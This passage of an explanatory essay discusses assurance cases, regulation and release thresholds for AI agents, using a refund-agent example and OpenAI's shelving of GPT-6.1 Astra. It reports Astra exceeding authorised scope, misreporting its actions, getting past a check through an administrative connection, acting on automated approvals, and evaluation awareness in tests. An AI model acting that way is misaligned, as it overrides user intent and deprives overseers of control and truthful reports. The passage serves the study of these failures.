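For example, the shop might claim that from March to May, on orders from its own website, the agent will make a wrong payment on at most 1% of requests, and that no payment will exceed the price of the order. The figures below are hypothetical.

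| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments are rare in ordinary use | 4 wrong payments in 1,000 random requests during the limited release, so at most 0.92% with 95% confidence | Spring requests resemble those in the release, and staff recognised every wrong payment | A new model or prompt, or a second check that finds missed errors |
| Brief timeouts rarely cause a wrong or double refund | 59 clean runs on different requests, some with a first payment that had gone through | Real outages resemble the simulated ones | An outage that also delays the refund records |
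| No refund exceeds the order price | The payment tool refuses larger refunds | The agent has no other way to pay, and recorded prices are right | A password in a file that the agent can read |
| Staff will notice a sharp rise in wrong payments | A weekly check of 200 payments | Staff choose payments at random and look at the order records | Staff who rely on the agent's own summary |

Laying out the case this way shows what to do when something changes. If the provider updates the model, the evidence for the first two rows no longer applies and the shop has to test again. The payment tool still enforces the third row, but the shop should review the assumption beside it. Astra's workaround with the administrative connection shows how an agent might get past a check that covers only the usual route.

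The dates in the claim matter as well, since the case provides no support for using the agent on January's returned presents.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) structures its argument about misaligned models similarly, although on a far larger subject. It claims, among other things, that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected. It supports this with four claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, these models' training, and tests of their behaviour. Two of the four are only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger overall conclusion depends on how independent the four lines of evidence are. Anthropic also notes that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, which would weaken the evidence from behavioural tests.

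The structure of an assurance case can also make a weak argument look strong, since the people who write it usually want to release the product. A reviewer from outside the team is more likely to think of defeaters that its members missed.

### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness but sets no minimum score. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but a shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

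An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting standards to turn the general duties, including robustness, into requirements developers can check. That work ran late, which the European Commission gave as a reason for proposing the postponement.

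The Act leaves most rules for aircraft to aviation law, which must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. EASA responded with NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The agency planned a second proposal to add them to the rules for particular parts of aviation.

Industry and regulators have also been writing a technical standard for machine learning in aircraft, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The joint committee responsible for it has existed since 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. A presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) that month gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, which lists the committee's documents, still shows the standard as a draft and gives a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting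 information and worked use cases are due in June 2027.

| Rule or standard | Status in early December 2026 | Numerical threshold for robustness |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | None; the developer states the accuracy achieved |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Left to the developer, within existing aircraft safety rules |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Unpublished draft | Left to the safety assessment of each system |

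Older aviation rules include numerical safety targets. Rabanser and colleagues cite the FAA's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which applies whatever technology causes the error. The target doesn't specify how often a neural network must find the runway in fog, so engineers have to derive that figure for each aircraft and use.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers of general-purpose models mostly set their own bar for release. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*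 (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of staying within authorised scope and one of reporting what it had done.

An ordinary accuracy score could have missed both faults, because an agent can finish a task correctly while exceeding its permissions or misreporting its methods. The faults would also weaken safeguards after release. A shop that limits its agent to one payment tool relies on the agent to stay within that limit wherever software doesn't enforce it, and staff who read the agent's reports rely on them to be true.

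Evaluation awareness gives OpenAI less reason to doubt this poor result than to doubt a good one. If models tend to behave better when they suspect a test, GPT-6.1 Astra might have behaved worse in use than it did in the tests. It might also have behaved better, since OpenAI notes that a model may be careless because it thinks it is in a toy environment. But the UK institute's investigation shows how a model can mistake real people for part of such an environment.

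In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. A company under more commercial pressure could look at similar results and release the model.

### Mandatory thresholds before release

The case for a legal minimum relies on a comparison with fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Rabanser and colleagues point out that certification in these fields requires systems to behave consistently, limit the severity of their failures, and degrade predictably under stress. Engineers there set explicit probabilities for the worst outcomes. By contrast, developers have released agents that did well in internal assessments and then failed in use. If more capable agents aren't automatically more reliable, as the researchers argue, a regulator could reasonably require evidence of reliability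 before release.

The analogy with aviation supports a limit on severe harm better than a pass mark on a test. An aircraft maker would need about three billion flight hours without a catastrophic error to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that such errors occur less than once per billion hours. One aircraft would take roughly 340,000 years of continuous flying to reach that total. Aviation relies instead on backup systems, the known failure rates of physical parts, and strict rules for developing software. Agents built on language models have no comparable record of component failures, and two copies of a model can make the same mistake.

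Opponents of a threshold can also argue that the measures are too immature to use in law. The Princeton study found much smaller losses from tool faults than *AgentPerturb* found from its changes, so whether an agent passed could depend on which changes the regulator chose. A public test would also encourage developers to tune their agents to it. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US project that ran from 2021 to 2024, describes uncertainty even in aviation about how to certify machine learning systems with confidence.

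This objection is strong against setting one number for every agent, but weaker against requiring each developer to state the conditions an agent must handle, set a threshold for each, and publish the evidence. A regulator could then reject a threshold that was too low for the possible harm. The shop's requirements show that a developer can do this for a narrow job without an agreed general measure of reliability.

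The other main objection is that people often catch an agent's errors before they do harm. If 8% of the refunds an agent drafts are wrong and staff catch nine in ten of those errors, only 0.8% of refunds go out wrong. A legal minimum for the agent alone would leave out the staff's checks and could keep a useful tool off the market. But the benefit depends on how many errors staff catch. If they stop reading closely and catch only half, 4% of refunds go out wrong.

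Review also works only if the agent waits for it. OpenAI reports that in 81% of the runs examined from the UK institute's simulated security tests, Astra tried to ask the user for permission before certain actions. In 27%, it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and its reasoning shows that it sometimes recognised them as automated. A shop that relies on human review should therefore have the payment tool hold each refund until a member of staff approves it. The shop should also measure how many errors its staff catch by adding some refunds it knows are wrong to the drafts they review, and cancel any of these that they approve.
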